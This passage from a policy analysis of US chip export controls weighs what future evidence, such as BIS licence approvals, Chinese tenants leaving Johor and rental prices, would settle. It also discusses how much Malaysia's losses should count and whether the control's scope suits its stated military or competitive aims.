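Some of these disputes will become easier to settle in the next year or two. If Chinese factories double their output in 2027, strict controls will be less valuable than in Rhodium's slow-growth case. The number of licences BIS approves and the number of Chinese tenants that leave Johor will show whether the rule stops more than half of the rentals, which it must do to cause a six-month delay. Rental prices will show whether Asian operators have found other customers.

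Nobody can observe how quickly China would have built up its chip industry without American controls. It may also be unclear whether automated research will give the leader a lasting advantage until one country has it, and by then it will be too late to choose a different limit.

Even if everyone accepted the same numbers, other disagreements would remain, including over how much the losses of third countries should count. An American official may give little weight to a Malaysian landlord's empty building, but a Malaysian minister will not, and Malaysia had no say in where BIS set the limit.

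Whether the line is too broad also depends on the purpose of the control. BIS justifies the control by pointing to weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, while ChinaTalk measures its success by the size of the American lead. In the illustration, the five large internet companies count as targets and lose nearly 500,000 chips under BIS's limit. Treating them as targets is right if the aim is to preserve the lead. But most of those chips are probably running shopping assistants, video tools and ordinary chatbots, so if the aim is only to stop military and intelligence use, losing them is a cost of a line that is too broad.
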